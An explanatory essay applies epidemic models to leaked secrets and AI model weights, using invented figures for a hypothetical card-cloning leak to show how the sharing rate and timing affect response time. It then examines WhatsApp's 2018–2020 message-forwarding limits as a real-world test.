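# How slowing the spread of a leaked technique or AI model buys time to respond

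## What it means to treat a leak as an epidemic

A leak occurs when a technique, document or file escapes the group meant to hold it. The secret then often spreads like an infectious disease, with one person passing it to a few others and some of them passing it on. Epidemiologists have tools for describing such chains, and since the middle of the twentieth century mathematicians and physicists have used them to describe how ideas and rumours travel. The same tools can help estimate how long the people threatened by a leak have before anyone who wants the secret can get it.

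Suppose a small laboratory finds a cheap way to clone a common type of bank card. A technician there describes it to a former colleague over dinner. The colleague tells nobody for two weeks, then shows it to two friends at work. One of them keeps it secret, but the other explains it to several acquaintances in another city. Months later, a stranger of modest skill finds the method and starts cloning cards. After the dinner, the laboratory could not make the method secret again, but when the stranger would get it still depended on how many people passed it on and how quickly. If the second friend had told one person instead of several, or if everyone had waited a month before speaking, the banks would have had longer to replace the cards.

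Secrecy can be useful even if the secret eventually gets out. The people guarding it may be unable to prevent a leak but still able to influence how fast it spreads, and a modest cut in the number of people each person tells compounds at every link of the chain. A commenter in an online debate about secrecy in AI research, who had spent much of a career around people trying to keep secrets, wrote that beyond two or three people secrecy is "more about controlling diffusion rates than about creating absolute barriers". The same commenter argued that small research groups that go quiet slow down their allies more than their adversaries, and that a group's control ends roughly where its own community does. Those are fair limits on the idea, but a group can usually still exert some control over the rate of spread after a leak.

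### The terms

A *holder* is any person or organisation that has the leaked item and could pass it on. The *reproduction number*, or R, is the average number of new holders to whom one holder passes the item. If R is above one, each round of sharing is larger than the last, and if it is below one, the rounds shrink until sharing stops. The *generation time* is the average time between receiving the item and passing it on. The speed of a leak depends on both R and the generation time. If every holder passes the item to two others after a day, it goes through about thirty rounds of sharing in a month, but if every holder waits a month, it goes through only one. A guard can therefore slow a leak by getting holders to pass the item to fewer others or to wait longer before doing so.

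A *hub* is a person, group or site that passes the item to far more others than the average holder does. Hubs raise R by more than their number suggests, because someone with many contacts is both more likely to receive the item and able to give it to more people. *The Basic Reproduction Number*, a set of epidemiology notes, gives the standard correction, which is to multiply the R of an evenly mixed population by one plus the square of the coefficient of variation in contacts (their standard deviation divided by their mean). If the standard deviation equals the mean, R doubles. Silencing a few hubs therefore lowers R more than silencing the same number of ordinary holders.

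Averages also predict spread poorly when only a handful of people have the secret. It may go unnoticed for a year and then spread suddenly because it has reached someone who sees how to use it. Vitanov and Ausloos (2012), in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion*, recommend equations that include chance for small systems like this, where fluctuations matter.

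*Public posting* is the moment when one holder puts the item where anyone can get it. After that R matters little, because the item no longer spreads mainly from person to person. Vitanov and Ausloos survey models of both kinds of spread. In the word-of-mouth model, a newcomer's chance of picking up a technology rises with the number of people already using it, so adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off in an S-shaped curve. In the broadcasting model, the influence comes from an outside source, such as the mass media, and does not depend on how many users there are. A mixed model adds the two influences. Posting a secret on the internet suddenly and greatly increases the broadcast influence, and persuading holders to be discreet does not reduce it.

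*Wide availability* is the point at which people with ordinary skill and money can get the item and use it. It may come well after public posting. According to Vitanov and Ausloos, people often take at least ten times as long to adopt a technology as news of it takes to reach them. The *head start* is the time from the first chance to respond, not from the leak, to wide availability. If the banks in the example hear of the cloning method only when the stranger does, its slow spread has given them no extra time to respond.

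### Ideas, techniques and files

Most secrets do little harm when they get out. For those that do, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The paper catalogues the ways knowledge can do harm but does not try to weigh them against the benefits of openness.

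The catalogue distinguishes an idea hazard, a general idea that is dangerous even without details, from a data hazard, which consists of dangerous specifics such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. "Data" is too broad a category for judging how fast something will spread, because a blueprint helps only people who can build from it, while anyone who copies a computer program can run it. A better division separates the idea that something is possible, the technique for doing it, and the file that works when copied.

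An idea is the hardest kind of leak to slow. Someone can pass it on in a single sentence, with no skill and in hardly any time, so its generation time may be a matter of minutes. An idea can also spread without being explained, because others can learn from a visible success. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will manage to build one.

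A technique spreads more slowly because a document seldom contains all of it. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or from a teacher. Vitanov and Ausloos write that new knowledge typically starts out purely tacit, and that somebody has to codify it before anyone can store it in a textbook or on a disk. Until then, it spreads only as fast as people can learn it in these ways. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, studied physicists' adoption of Feynman diagrams, a method of calculation, and report that in the early years it passed almost always through personal contact. Some epidemic models represent this kind of delay with an "exposed" class of people who have met the idea but cannot yet use it, like patients incubating a disease before becoming infectious. A long incubation lengthens the generation time even if nobody guards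 the technique, but a good tutorial removes that protection.

A file that works when copied, such as a stolen hacking program or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), has almost no incubation period. The recipient doesn't need to understand the file, only to have a computer that can run it. Copies don't degrade, and whoever shares the file still has it. One upload can supply everyone, so public posting is the main danger. Before it leaks, though, a file is probably the easiest of the three to guard, because its owner can list the machines that hold it and a large file takes time to move.

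Real leaks tend to mix these. News that a file exists is itself an idea, and it sends people looking for the file.

### Where the comparison came from

In the late nineteenth century, social psychologists such as Tarde and Baldwin described ideas as contagious (Ducasse 2026, *Propagation of opinions on a network*). In 1927 Kermack and McKendrick divided a population into people who could catch a disease, people who had it, and people who had recovered, and wrote equations for the movement between the groups. William Goffman, a mathematician at Western Reserve University in Cleveland, and a medical colleague, Vaun Newill, applied this scheme to knowledge in 1964. In their version, "infectives" host an idea, "susceptibles" could pick it up, and "removals" drop out, while a book or journal article carries the idea between people as an insect might carry a disease (Harmon 2008, *Remembering William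 Goffman*). Their examples included the ideas of Newton, Darwin and Freud, and they allowed for people who transmit an idea without being taken in by it. In their model an idea spreads widely only when the number of susceptibles exceeds a threshold, which is roughly the rate at which infectives drop out divided by the rate at which contact converts people. For a leak, that would mean that a secret of interest to only a few specialists may not spread far.

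Later in the same year, and in the same journal, Daley and Kendall (1964) replied in *Epidemics and Rumours* that a rumour can be modelled in several ways, and that even the broad results need not match what the analogy with disease suggests. Their own model rests on the observation that people don't enjoy telling stale news. Under its rules, as Hayes (2005) describes them in *Rumours and Errours*, an "ignorant" who meets a "spreader" becomes a spreader too, while a spreader who meets anyone who already knows the rumour loses interest and becomes a "stifler". A rumour that starts with one person reaches about 80 per cent of the population before it dies out. The model has no threshold, though. At the beginning everyone a spreader meets is ignorant, so nothing stops the telling, and Ducasse stresses that the rumour spreads however few people start it. Halving the rate at which spreaders win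 over ignorants, with the rest of the model unchanged, slows the rumour and reduces its final reach to about 58 per cent, but doesn't prevent it from spreading.

The right model for a leak depends on why holders stop sharing it. Someone who shares a secret because they enjoy telling it behaves like one of Daley and Kendall's spreaders. A holder who decides on the first day to tell nobody is closer to an infected person who drops out before infecting anyone, and if enough holders do this, the leak can stop spreading.

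"Information epidemiology" is also a name for infodemiology, a different subject. According to *Infodemics and infodemiology*, Gunther Eysenbach coined the shorter word in 2002 for the study of health information and misinformation. *Infodemiology and Infoveillance* (Eysenbach, 2009) gives examples such as analysing search-engine queries to predict influenza outbreaks and monitoring anti-vaccination sites. Much of that work is about people believing false information, whereas a leak is a problem because the information is true.

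### How ideas differ from germs

Daley and Kendall's warning also applies to leaks. As Bettencourt and colleagues point out, passing on an idea is usually a conscious act by the giver, the receiver or both. A child with measles infects a waiting room without choosing to, but someone holding a leaked item decides whom to tell, and may be influenced by a contract, loyalty, fear of prosecution or a friend's request to keep quiet. All of these can lower R for a leak, though they have no effect on a virus. But a holder can also choose to post the item for the whole world in an afternoon, and no patient can spread an infection that widely so quickly.

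People avoid the sick in an outbreak, but they seek out someone who knows something useful, so the susceptibles in a leak try to acquire the idea. Goffman and Newill had already remarked that most epidemics of ideas are welcome. Trying to suppress a leak can also attract more susceptibles. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. But demand can also slow a leak. A company that has obtained a rival's method gains nothing by giving it to a third firm, so the more valuable a secret is, the more reason some of its holders have to keep it to themselves. It is hard to say in general which effect is stronger.

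The body clears many infections by itself, but nobody recovers from knowing something. As Bettencourt and colleagues put it, an idea has no immune system working against it. Several of the physicists in their data stopped publishing in areas that used Feynman diagrams and later came back to them. The contrast is imperfect because some diseases, such as HIV, also stay with the patient for life. But while a quarantine can end when the infection does, a holder who has kept quiet for a year can still talk later, so the restraint has to last for as long as the secret matters. Deleting a stolen file achieves little unless it is the last copy.

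Someone with no link to the original leak can also work out the secret on their own. Discretion among the people who already know it does nothing to slow this independent discovery.

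## A hypothetical leak worked through in numbers

In this example, the laboratory with the card-cloning method has 30 staff who all know it, and one of them talks. The section follows the leak week by week. Every figure is invented, and nobody guarding a real secret would know the corresponding figures in advance. The example is useful for showing how much the delay changes when one of the inputs changes.

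### How the leak starts

Conjecture, an AI safety research company, worked out the odds for a group of this size in its staff rules, the *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). If each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.99 to the power of 30, or 74 per cent. If each has a 95 per cent chance, this falls to 21 per cent, and at 90 per cent it falls to 4 per cent. The policy concludes that secrets shared with the whole company will get out because "trust does not scale". Its remedy is a written list of names for each secret project. If the card laboratory had told only five of its 30 staff, each 95 per cent reliable, the method would have had a 77 per cent chance of staying secret.

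According to a 2010 post on the blog The Noisy Channel, a company of 20,000 people would have a 99 per cent chance of leaking a secret even if each person were about 99.98 per cent reliable. With equally reliable people, a firm of 900 would leak a given secret less than 20 per cent of the time, and a firm of 90 about 2 per cent of the time.

Both calculations assume that each person decides whether to talk independently of everyone else. If the same grievance tempts the whole staff at once, leaks cluster, and the secret is more likely to survive than the calculations suggest. The blog post points to an error in the other direction, since people in large organisations probably leak more readily because they have less stake in the outcome. The calculations also leave out time, which has a large effect. Conjecture remarks that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. If each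 person has a 95 per cent chance of staying quiet for one year, the chance that all 30 stay quiet for two years is about 5 per cent.

So the laboratory should expect a leak. The rest of the arithmetic is about what happens afterwards.

### Compounding

The technician tells the former colleague about the method over dinner, and the colleague becomes the first holder outside the laboratory. We assume that each holder waits a week, passes the method to R new people and then stops sharing it, and that there are always more people who want it. If the first holder is generation zero and the people that holder tells are generation one, then generation k contains R^k new holders.

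The eighth generation has 3^8 = 6,561 new holders at R = 3 and 2^8 = 256 at R = 2. Cutting the number of people each holder tells by one third, from three to two, lowers the number of new holders after eight weeks by 96 per cent, without anyone having to be especially discreet.

We can turn this into a delay by counting everyone who has ever received the method and using 10,000 holders as a stand-in for wide availability. After k weeks the total is 1 + R + R^2 + … + R^k, which equals (R^(k+1) − 1)/(R − 1).

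| R | New holders in the eighth generation | Weeks until 10,000 people hold the method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,561 | 9 |
| 2 | 256 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 26 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 41 |

The same reduction in R gains more time when R is already low. Cutting R from 3 to 2 adds four weeks to the time the total takes to reach 10,000, while cutting it from 1.5 to 1.2 adds twenty. At R = 1.1, the total takes 72 weeks to get there.

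Below R = 1 it normally doesn't get there, because the expected total, including the first holder, is only 1/(1 − R). At R = 0.9 that comes to ten people, but the total varies widely from leak to leak. If the number of people each holder tells follows a Poisson distribution (explained below), about 41 per cent of chains stop at the first holder, and the standard deviation of the total is 30. A guard who has got R down to 0.9 should expect most leaks to reach only a few people and an occasional one to reach a hundred or more.

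The threshold at one does not depend on people doing the sharing. *Using an Epidemiological Approach to Maximize Data Survival* (Makhoul, Guyeux and colleagues, 2018) studied networks of small sensors that copy data to one another so that it outlives attacks on single devices. It found the same threshold, although the aim was to help the data spread rather than to contain it, as a guard would.

Measurements are needed to tell whether people in a real network would respond to a modest limit on sharing as the table suggests. WhatsApp's limits on forwarding messages came close to testing this.

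### How long holders wait

A short formula approximates the last column of the table. The newest generation reaches N people when R^k = N. Taking natural logarithms (written ln) of both sides gives k = (ln N)/(ln R). If each generation takes a time T, then

time to N holders ≈ T × (ln N)/(ln R).

For 10,000 holders at R = 3, this formula gives 8.4 weeks, close to the nine in the table. It is less accurate when R is near one, because it counts only the newest generation, and in a slow leak the earlier generations make up most of the total. At R = 1.2 it gives 50.5 weeks, compared with 41 in the table. Replacing N with N × (1 − 1/R) accounts for the earlier generations and gives 40.7 weeks.

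The time a leak takes to reach a given number of people is proportional to the generation time T. If every holder waited two weeks instead of one, 10,000 people would have the method after 18 weeks at R = 3 and after 82 weeks at R = 1.2. Persuading holders to wait eleven days rather than seven slows the leak about as much as persuading them to tell two people rather than three. But however long holders wait, the leak will end only if R falls below 1.

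Dividing ln R by T gives r, the rate at which the number of holders multiplies. Epidemiologists use the same relation. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, for instance, writes it as R = e^(rT) and gives the doubling time as (ln 2)/r. The relation between R and r is exact only if every generation takes the same time.

Real holders wait different lengths of time before passing the item on, and this variation makes the leak spread faster. Someone who talks on the first day starts a new branch that is already growing while the others are still waiting. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives the general formula, in which r depends on the whole distribution of waiting times as well as on their average. If a holder is equally likely to pass the item on at any moment, however long they have had it, r is (R −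 1)/T. With R = 3 and an average wait of a week, the number of holders would double every two and a half days, against nearly four and a half days if everyone waited exactly a week.

The gap appears in real outbreaks too. *The effect of travel restrictions* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020) simulated the early spread of COVID-19 and estimated an R of 2.57 with an average generation time of 7.5 days. The simple relation turns those figures into a doubling time of 5.5 days, but the simulation, in which the wait before passing on the infection varies, gave 4.2 days. So an embargo that holds back the most impatient people slows a leak more than one that lengthens the average wait but leaves a few people free to talk immediately.

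### Acting early or late

So far the restraint has been in place from the beginning, but the laboratory would usually discover the leak some weeks after it started. Suppose R is 3 until then, and the laboratory permanently halves it to 1.5.

| When R falls from 3 to 1.5 | Weeks until 10,000 people hold the method | Weeks gained |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 21 | 12 |
| After week 2 | 17 | 8 |
| After week 4 | 14 | 5 |
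| After week 6 | 11 | 2 |
| After week 8 | 9 | 0 |

After week 4 only 121 people have the method, about one per cent of the 10,000, but more than half of the possible delay is already lost. The leak spreads as far in one week at R = 3 as it would in 2.7 weeks at R = 1.5 (ln 3 divided by ln 1.5), so each week of inaction shortens the eventual delay by 1.7 weeks. The loss is roughly the same for every week, though the early weeks look harmless because so few people have the method.

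*Back-projection of COVID-19 diagnosis counts to assess infection incidence and control measures* estimated how much the timing of control mattered in a real epidemic, that of COVID-19 in Australia. It reconstructed when infections had occurred and then changed the date on which growth slowed. The actual slowdown coincided with border closures and the first distancing rules in late March 2020. Control one week later would have led to 35,050 infections, almost five times as many, while control one week earlier would have limited the total to 1,735. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because the estimate assumes that the measures caused the slowdown and would have worked equally well on another date.

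Acting early on a leaked secret requires someone to notice the leak while it is small, and a leak with 13 holders produces few signs. The table leaves out this practical difficulty.

### Removing holders once

The laboratory might prefer a single big effort to a lasting change in how people behave. Suppose that at the end of week 4 its lawyers find nine in ten holders and permanently stop all of them from sharing the leak. The remaining holders keep spreading it as before, at R = 3.

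That sounds like a near-total victory. But of the 81 people in the newest generation about eight are left, and the leak had nine new holders in week 2. The operation has set the clock back by about two weeks. In general, removing a fraction f of the current holders buys

T × ln(1/(1 − f))/(ln R),

which for f = 0.9 and R = 3 is (ln 10)/(ln 3), or 2.1 weeks. Removing half of them buys four and a half days, and removing 99 per cent buys 4.2 weeks.

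The delay from a lasting cut in R grows over time. Halving R after week 4 delays the 10,000th holder by five weeks and the millionth by twelve, while the lawyers' sweep delays both by about two. The sweep gains more time if the leak is slow to begin with. At R = 1.2, removing nine holders in ten gains 12.6 weeks. The formula does not apply when so few people have the secret that the sweep might catch all of them, which would end the leak.

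Travel restrictions in an epidemic follow the same logarithm, for a slightly different reason. They reduce the number of infected people who leave but don't slow the outbreak where it began. In *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread* (2011), Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues studied the 2009 influenza pandemic, when air traffic to and from Mexico fell by about 40 per cent. In their simulations, this drop delayed the virus's arrival in other countries by less than three days on average, and even a 90 per cent drop would have delayed it by only about two weeks. They explain the result with a formula in which the delay is the epidemic's growth timescale multiplied by a logarithm of the reduction. With their estimates of an R of 1.75 and a generation time of 3.6 days, the sweep formula gives 3.3 days for the 40 per cent cut and 15 days for the 90 per cent cut, close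 to the results of their much more detailed simulation.

In the best-known case, China closed the city of Wuhan to travel on 23 January 2020. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that this delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only 3 to 5 days. By then, in their model, about 7,500 people outside Wuhan already had the virus. Tian et al., in *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days*, likewise concluded that the restrictions came too late to stop the virus reaching 262 cities within 28 days. The ban did more for other countries. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that it initially cut cases exported from mainland China by 77 per cent, since most had come from Wuhan, but exports from other Chinese cities picked up again within weeks.

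The same simulations also included a cut in transmission itself. Reducing travel to and from mainland China by 90 per cent, with nothing else changed, delayed the epidemic there by no more than two weeks. Adding a 25 per cent reduction in transmissibility moved the peak from late April or early May to late June. These delays are modelled, and nobody can observe the epidemic that would have happened without the ban, but the pattern matches the card leak. Stopping the former colleague's circle from talking to outsiders, while its members go on telling one another, is like imposing a travel ban. It may delay the spread by a few days, or by a couple of weeks if the laboratory acts before anyone outside the circle has the method.

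### Luck

Holders tell 1.2 people on average, but some tell several and some tell none. This variation matters most at the beginning, when the whole leak may depend on whether one person happens to talk.

The simplest assumption is that the number of people each holder tells follows a Poisson distribution, which arises when a holder has many small, independent chances of telling someone. At R = 3 about 5 per cent of holders tell nobody, and at R = 1.2 about 30 per cent do. If all the early holders happen to tell nobody, the leak dies out even though R is above one.

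To find how often that happens, let q be the probability that a chain started by one holder eventually dies out. It dies out if every person the holder tells starts a chain that dies out. If the holder tells j people, the probability of this is q^j, and averaging over the possible values of j gives the equation q = e^(−R(1 − q)). Solving this numerically gives 6 per cent at R = 3, 20 per cent at R = 2, 42 per cent at R = 1.5 and 69 per cent at R = 1.2.

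So a laboratory that had got R down to 1.2 before the dinner would have better than even odds that the leak died out by itself. Those odds fall quickly as more people share the method. If three technicians had each told a different friend, the chance that all three chains died out would be 32 per cent. Once 20 people are actively sharing the method, the chance that the leak dies out is less than one in a thousand.

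The averages in the earlier table include chains that die out by chance, so they understate the size of the chains that survive. At R = 1.2, surviving chains are about three times the average size in the long run, which puts them about six weeks ahead of the table. A leak at R = 1.2 will probably die out, but if it survives, it should reach 10,000 people after about 35 weeks rather than 41.

Uneven sharing makes a leak even more likely to die out. In *Moving beyond averages*, Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz (2006) give each infected person an individual reproduction number drawn from a skewed distribution, with the skew set by a parameter k. The smaller k is, the larger the share of transmission caused by a few people. Fitting the model to outbreak records, they estimated k at 0.16 for the respiratory disease SARS in Singapore in 2003. COVID-19 may have spread as unevenly. *Estimating the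 overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* puts k at about 0.1, which would mean that roughly a tenth of infected people caused 80 per cent of transmission.

If a few people do most of the telling and the average stays the same, the rest must tell fewer. Suppose the card leak has R = 3 and spreads as unevenly as SARS did in Singapore. Then 62 per cent of holders tell nobody, compared with 5 per cent under the Poisson assumption, and a chain started by one person has a 76 per cent chance of dying out rather than 6 per cent. At R = 1.2 the chance is 95 per cent. Most chains die out because none of the first few holders is one of the rare people who tell many others.

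When a leak does spread, its growth is sudden. In the simulations by Lloyd-Smith and colleagues, outbreaks in which the number of people each case infected varied more died out far more often, but those that survived reached 100 cases in fewer generations. They suggest that this is why SARS died out in many of the places it reached and spread explosively in a few cities. For someone guarding a secret, a quiet first month is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the leak has died, since it may have been passing among people who don't talk much.

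Lloyd-Smith and colleagues also found that isolating some people completely is more likely to end an outbreak than making everybody a little less infectious, when both lower R by the same amount. In the card leak, under the Poisson assumption, getting every holder to tell half as many people lowers R from 3 to 1.5 and gives the chain a 42 per cent chance of dying out. Silencing a random half of all holders also lowers R to 1.5, but gives the chain a 71 per cent chance of dying out. Much of this advantage remains even if the first holder talks at the old rate before either policy begins. Silencing a random half of the later holders then ends the chain 42 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent if each of them tells half as many people. However, silencing holders doesn't help if they have already passed the secret on.

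### Public posting and independent discovery

All of this applies only if the method spreads from person to person. At any point, one holder might post it online, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA model weights in 2023.

Suppose each person who is currently sharing the method has a small chance h of posting it in any given week, say 0.001, or one in a thousand. The danger in a given week is then h multiplied by the number of sharers, and the number of sharers is growing at the rate r. Actuaries have used the same mathematics since the nineteenth century for human mortality, where the risk of death rises by a fixed percentage with each year of age. With one sharer at the start, the probability that nobody has posted by time t is

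e^(−(h/r)(e^(rt) − 1)).

Setting this equal to one half and solving for t gives the median time to posting:

t = (1/r) × ln(1 + (r ln 2)/h).

With a generation time of one week, r equals ln R. Lowering R from 3 to 1.2 raises the median from 6.0 weeks to 26.6 weeks, a gain of 20.5 weeks.

These numbers are easier to understand in person-weeks. When h is one in a thousand, the chance that someone has posted the method reaches one half once the sharers have held it for a combined 693 person-weeks, which could be 693 people for one week or seven people for about two years. Lowering R makes the group take longer to accumulate those person-weeks, but it doesn't change how likely each person is to post the method in a given week.

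Making each holder more careful about posting adds surprisingly little time. If a stern warning cut h to a tenth of its value, the median at R = 3 would rise from 6.0 weeks to 8.1, a gain of 2.1 weeks, the same (ln 10)/(ln 3) as the lawyers' sweep. Research on influenza has found a similar imbalance. *The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza* considers a country where an outbreak is growing and 400 travellers leave each day, any of whom might carry the virus abroad. The median delay before it spreads to another country is 17 days if R is 3.5 and 57 days if R is 1.5. With R at 1.5, cutting the travellers to 100 a day adds only nine days, and cutting them to ten a day adds 26. The number of travellers corresponds to h, and it again matters less than the growth of the outbreak.

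The formula probably overstates the time gained by slowing a leak, because it assumes that only people who are currently sharing the file might post it. Someone who has kept a file for months can still upload it. If every past holder remains as likely to post as a new one, the medians become about 5.7 weeks at R = 3 and 17.6 at R = 1.2, and the gain shrinks from 20.5 weeks to about 12. The median falls more for the slow leak because a larger share of its holders have already finished sharing. The formula also ignores chance, which has the opposite effect on the estimate, because a chain that dies out early will probably never produce a posting.

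Other people working on card cloning may also invent the method. This case returns to the simpler version, in which only current sharers post, and assumes that the other people's chance of succeeding is the same every week, with a median time to success of 20 weeks. Whoever succeeds publishes at once, so the method is out as soon as a sharer posts it or someone else invents it.

| R | Median weeks until someone posts the leaked method | Median weeks until posting or independent discovery |
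|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| 1.5 | 13.9 | 11.7 |
| 1.2 | 26.6 | 16.8 |

Independent discovery hardly affects the fast leak, which is usually over before a rival makes the same discovery, but it shortens the slow one by almost ten weeks. Cutting R from 3 to 1.2 therefore gains 11 weeks instead of 20.5. Further restraint soon reaches a limit, because the median would be 20 weeks even if the technician had told no one.

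The value of discretion therefore depends on how close others are to the same discovery, which people keeping a secret often can't judge well. If the rivals' median were five weeks instead of 20, cutting R from 3 to 1.2 would move the combined median from 4.3 weeks to 4.9, so the laboratory would gain less than five days by preventing most of the sharing.

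## WhatsApp's limits on forwarding messages, 2018 to 2020

Between 2018 and 2020, WhatsApp repeatedly lowered the number of chats a user could forward a message to at once. The limits applied to more than a billion people and were close to a direct cut in R. The messages were mostly rumours, jokes and prayers rather than secrets, but they passed from person to person in the same way. The limits therefore offer some evidence on whether such a cut slows real sharing as the arithmetic suggests.

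### The limits and the reasons for them

WhatsApp users could originally forward a message to as many as 256 people at once, and nothing marked it as a forward, according to MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020). In India, false rumours about child kidnappers spread on the app and mobs attacked strangers. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) links the rumours to more than two dozen deaths. In July 2018 WhatsApp announced its first limits on forwarding, which Fortune (2018) reported as 20 chats worldwide and five in India.

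| Date | Most chats to which a user could forward a message at once |
|---|---|
| Before July 2018 | 256 |
| July 2018 | 20, or 5 in India |
| January 2019 | 5 worldwide |
| April 2020 | 1 for messages already forwarded many times, 5 for others |

WhatsApp's announcement, *More changes to forwarding* (2018), explains the limits as a way to keep the app private and intimate. It notes that Indians forward more than people in any other country, but doesn't mention the killings. WhatsApp was more direct in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when it wrote that forwarding had risen sharply and could contribute to misinformation.

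The limits still let one user reach many people. They applied to each act of forwarding, so a determined user could send the same message to five more chats a moment later. A chat could also be a group of up to 256 people, so one forward to five full groups reached almost 1,300. Even the one-chat limit allowed a forward to a full group, as a fact-checker at Agence France-Presse pointed out to Poynter (2020). In 2022 WhatsApp started to tighten the limits on forwarding to groups with a rule, reported by WABetaInfo, that an already forwarded message could go to only one group chat at a time.

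The one-chat limit also took effect late in a chain, because WhatsApp labels a message "forwarded many times" only once it is at least five forwards away from its original sender. Suppose someone posts a rumour in one chat, and one person in every chat it reaches forwards it to five other chats. The fifth round of forwarding takes it to 3,125 new chats. The limit then applies, so each of those forwarders can send it to only one other chat, and every later round also adds 3,125 new chats. In this example, the limit lowers R from 5 to 1, but only from the sixth round onwards.

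### A simulation of the limits

Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, used a model from epidemiology to estimate how much the limits slow a message. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that even the company can't read them, which makes its network hard to study. The researchers used invitation links to join public groups that discussed politics: 414 in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia, with about 389,000 users in all. Many users belonged to more than one group, and simulated messages could spread between groups through these users.

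The model puts every user in one of three states. A *susceptible* user hasn't received the message, an *exposed* user has received it in a group but hasn't shared it, and an *infected* user has shared it. One random user starts the spread. When infected users forward the message to their groups, every member of those groups becomes exposed. The virality parameter sets the chance that an exposed user becomes infected in each round, and the forwarding limit caps the number of groups one user can send the message to. The researchers tried limits of 5, 20 and 256, with virality ranging from 0.001 to 1.

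At a virality of 0.1, the message reached everyone within about 60 rounds under any of the limits, and lower limits slowed it only slightly. The limits had a much larger effect on the time until every user had shared the message. The paper's results section gives a general slowdown of about tenfold from forwarding limits at any level of virality. Its conclusion gives a maximum slowdown of a hundredfold, which a low limit such as five achieved compared with the original 256.

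For a leak, even the tenfold figure probably overstates the delay. It measures the time until the last user shares a message, which depends on the most isolated people in the network, and a secret becomes widely available long before it reaches them. The slight delay in reaching most users is a better guide to the extra time to respond.

The researchers also found that the limits did not stop highly viral content from reaching almost everyone, but this is partly a result of how they built the model. Infected users never lose interest, so in a connected network the message eventually reaches everyone, whatever the limit. Melo's doctoral thesis, *Activism and Misinformation on WhatsApp* (2022), explains that the model left out recovery to show how far a message goes when nothing stops it. Melo then added recovery, in the form of a fact-check that makes users immune to the rumour. The message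 no longer reached everyone when the chance of recovery was one hundredth of the virality, and it soon stopped spreading when the two were equal. Real fact-checks may not work as well. Melo cites earlier research in which more than 40 per cent of the misinformation shared in WhatsApp groups had already been debunked.

In another version of the simulation, all sharing of a message stopped after a set number of rounds. With a limit of five chats and a virality of 0.1, a message that lasted 100 rounds reached more than half of the users, and nearly all users shared one that lasted 150 rounds. At around 50 rounds, though, many users had received the message but not yet passed it on. Melo and colleagues saw this as a chance for the company to quarantine a suspect message by switching off forwarding before most recipients had shared it.

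That window may be short. The researchers also ran the simulation with delays drawn from how long real images had taken to reappear in the groups. Even with the five-chat limit, a message reached 60 per cent of users in the Indian groups within 200 minutes. In Brazil it took about two days to reach half of the users, and in Indonesia more than two weeks to reach 80 per cent. Messages spread quickly in India partly because some posting was automated, and more than half of the repeat posts there followed within ten minutes. Anyone running a quarantine in such a network would have to spot a dangerous message within hours, without being able to read it.

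### What the company measured

WhatsApp reported in April 2020 that its earlier limits had cut message forwards worldwide by 25 per cent. About two weeks after the one-chat limit began, it announced that the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70 per cent (The Next Web, *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits*, 2020).

Both figures count messages sent. They don't show how many people saw a message, how long it took to reach them, or whether harmful messages declined more than prayers and jokes. The company gave no comparison with users who didn't have the limit. Forwarding had surged just before the 70 per cent fall, so some of the fall may have been the surge subsiding. In *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), highly forwarded messages make up only about 1 per cent of the messages that users in India and Brazil donated to researchers, although the limits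 already applied to these users.

The 70 per cent figure also does not show that the cut compounded over successive rounds of forwarding. If people had been forwarding a much-forwarded message to 3.3 chats on average and now sent it to one, the number sent would fall by 70 per cent in a single round. Over several rounds the fall should have been larger, unless people found ways around the limit.

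The limit is easy to get around, because saving a picture and sending it afresh, or copying and pasting a text, starts a new chain with the count at zero. WhatsApp can't match the copy to the original because it can't see the contents. Part of the reported fall may be a shift from labelled messages to unlabelled copies. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 Brazilian political groups. Among copies of items that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times" at least once, 59 per cent carried no label.

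That percentage overstates evasion, because a message has no label in its first few forwards even if everybody follows the rules. Items that people had posted more than 100 times in the groups are better evidence of it. According to Melo, 14 per cent of these never received the label, so the strictest limit never applied to the copies the researchers saw.

Poynter (2019) describes a surge that happened despite the five-chat limit. After Brazil's education minister claimed that universities were full of naked people, the circulation of old pictures of nude students on WhatsApp rose by 950 per cent within 24 hours.

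### Compounding in real chains

Liu and colleagues found better evidence of compounding in a study of 5,953 groups in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh in 2023 and 2024. About 3,500 people donated the messages from their groups, and the researchers estimated the shape of each message's full chain from the part they could see. In an ordinary chain, each group that received a message passed it to 2.85 others on average, and the chain was 4.5 steps long. For misinformation, each group passed the message to 3.68 others, and the chain was 4.86 steps long. Although these differences are modest, the researchers estimated that harmful messages reached about five times as many people as ordinary ones.

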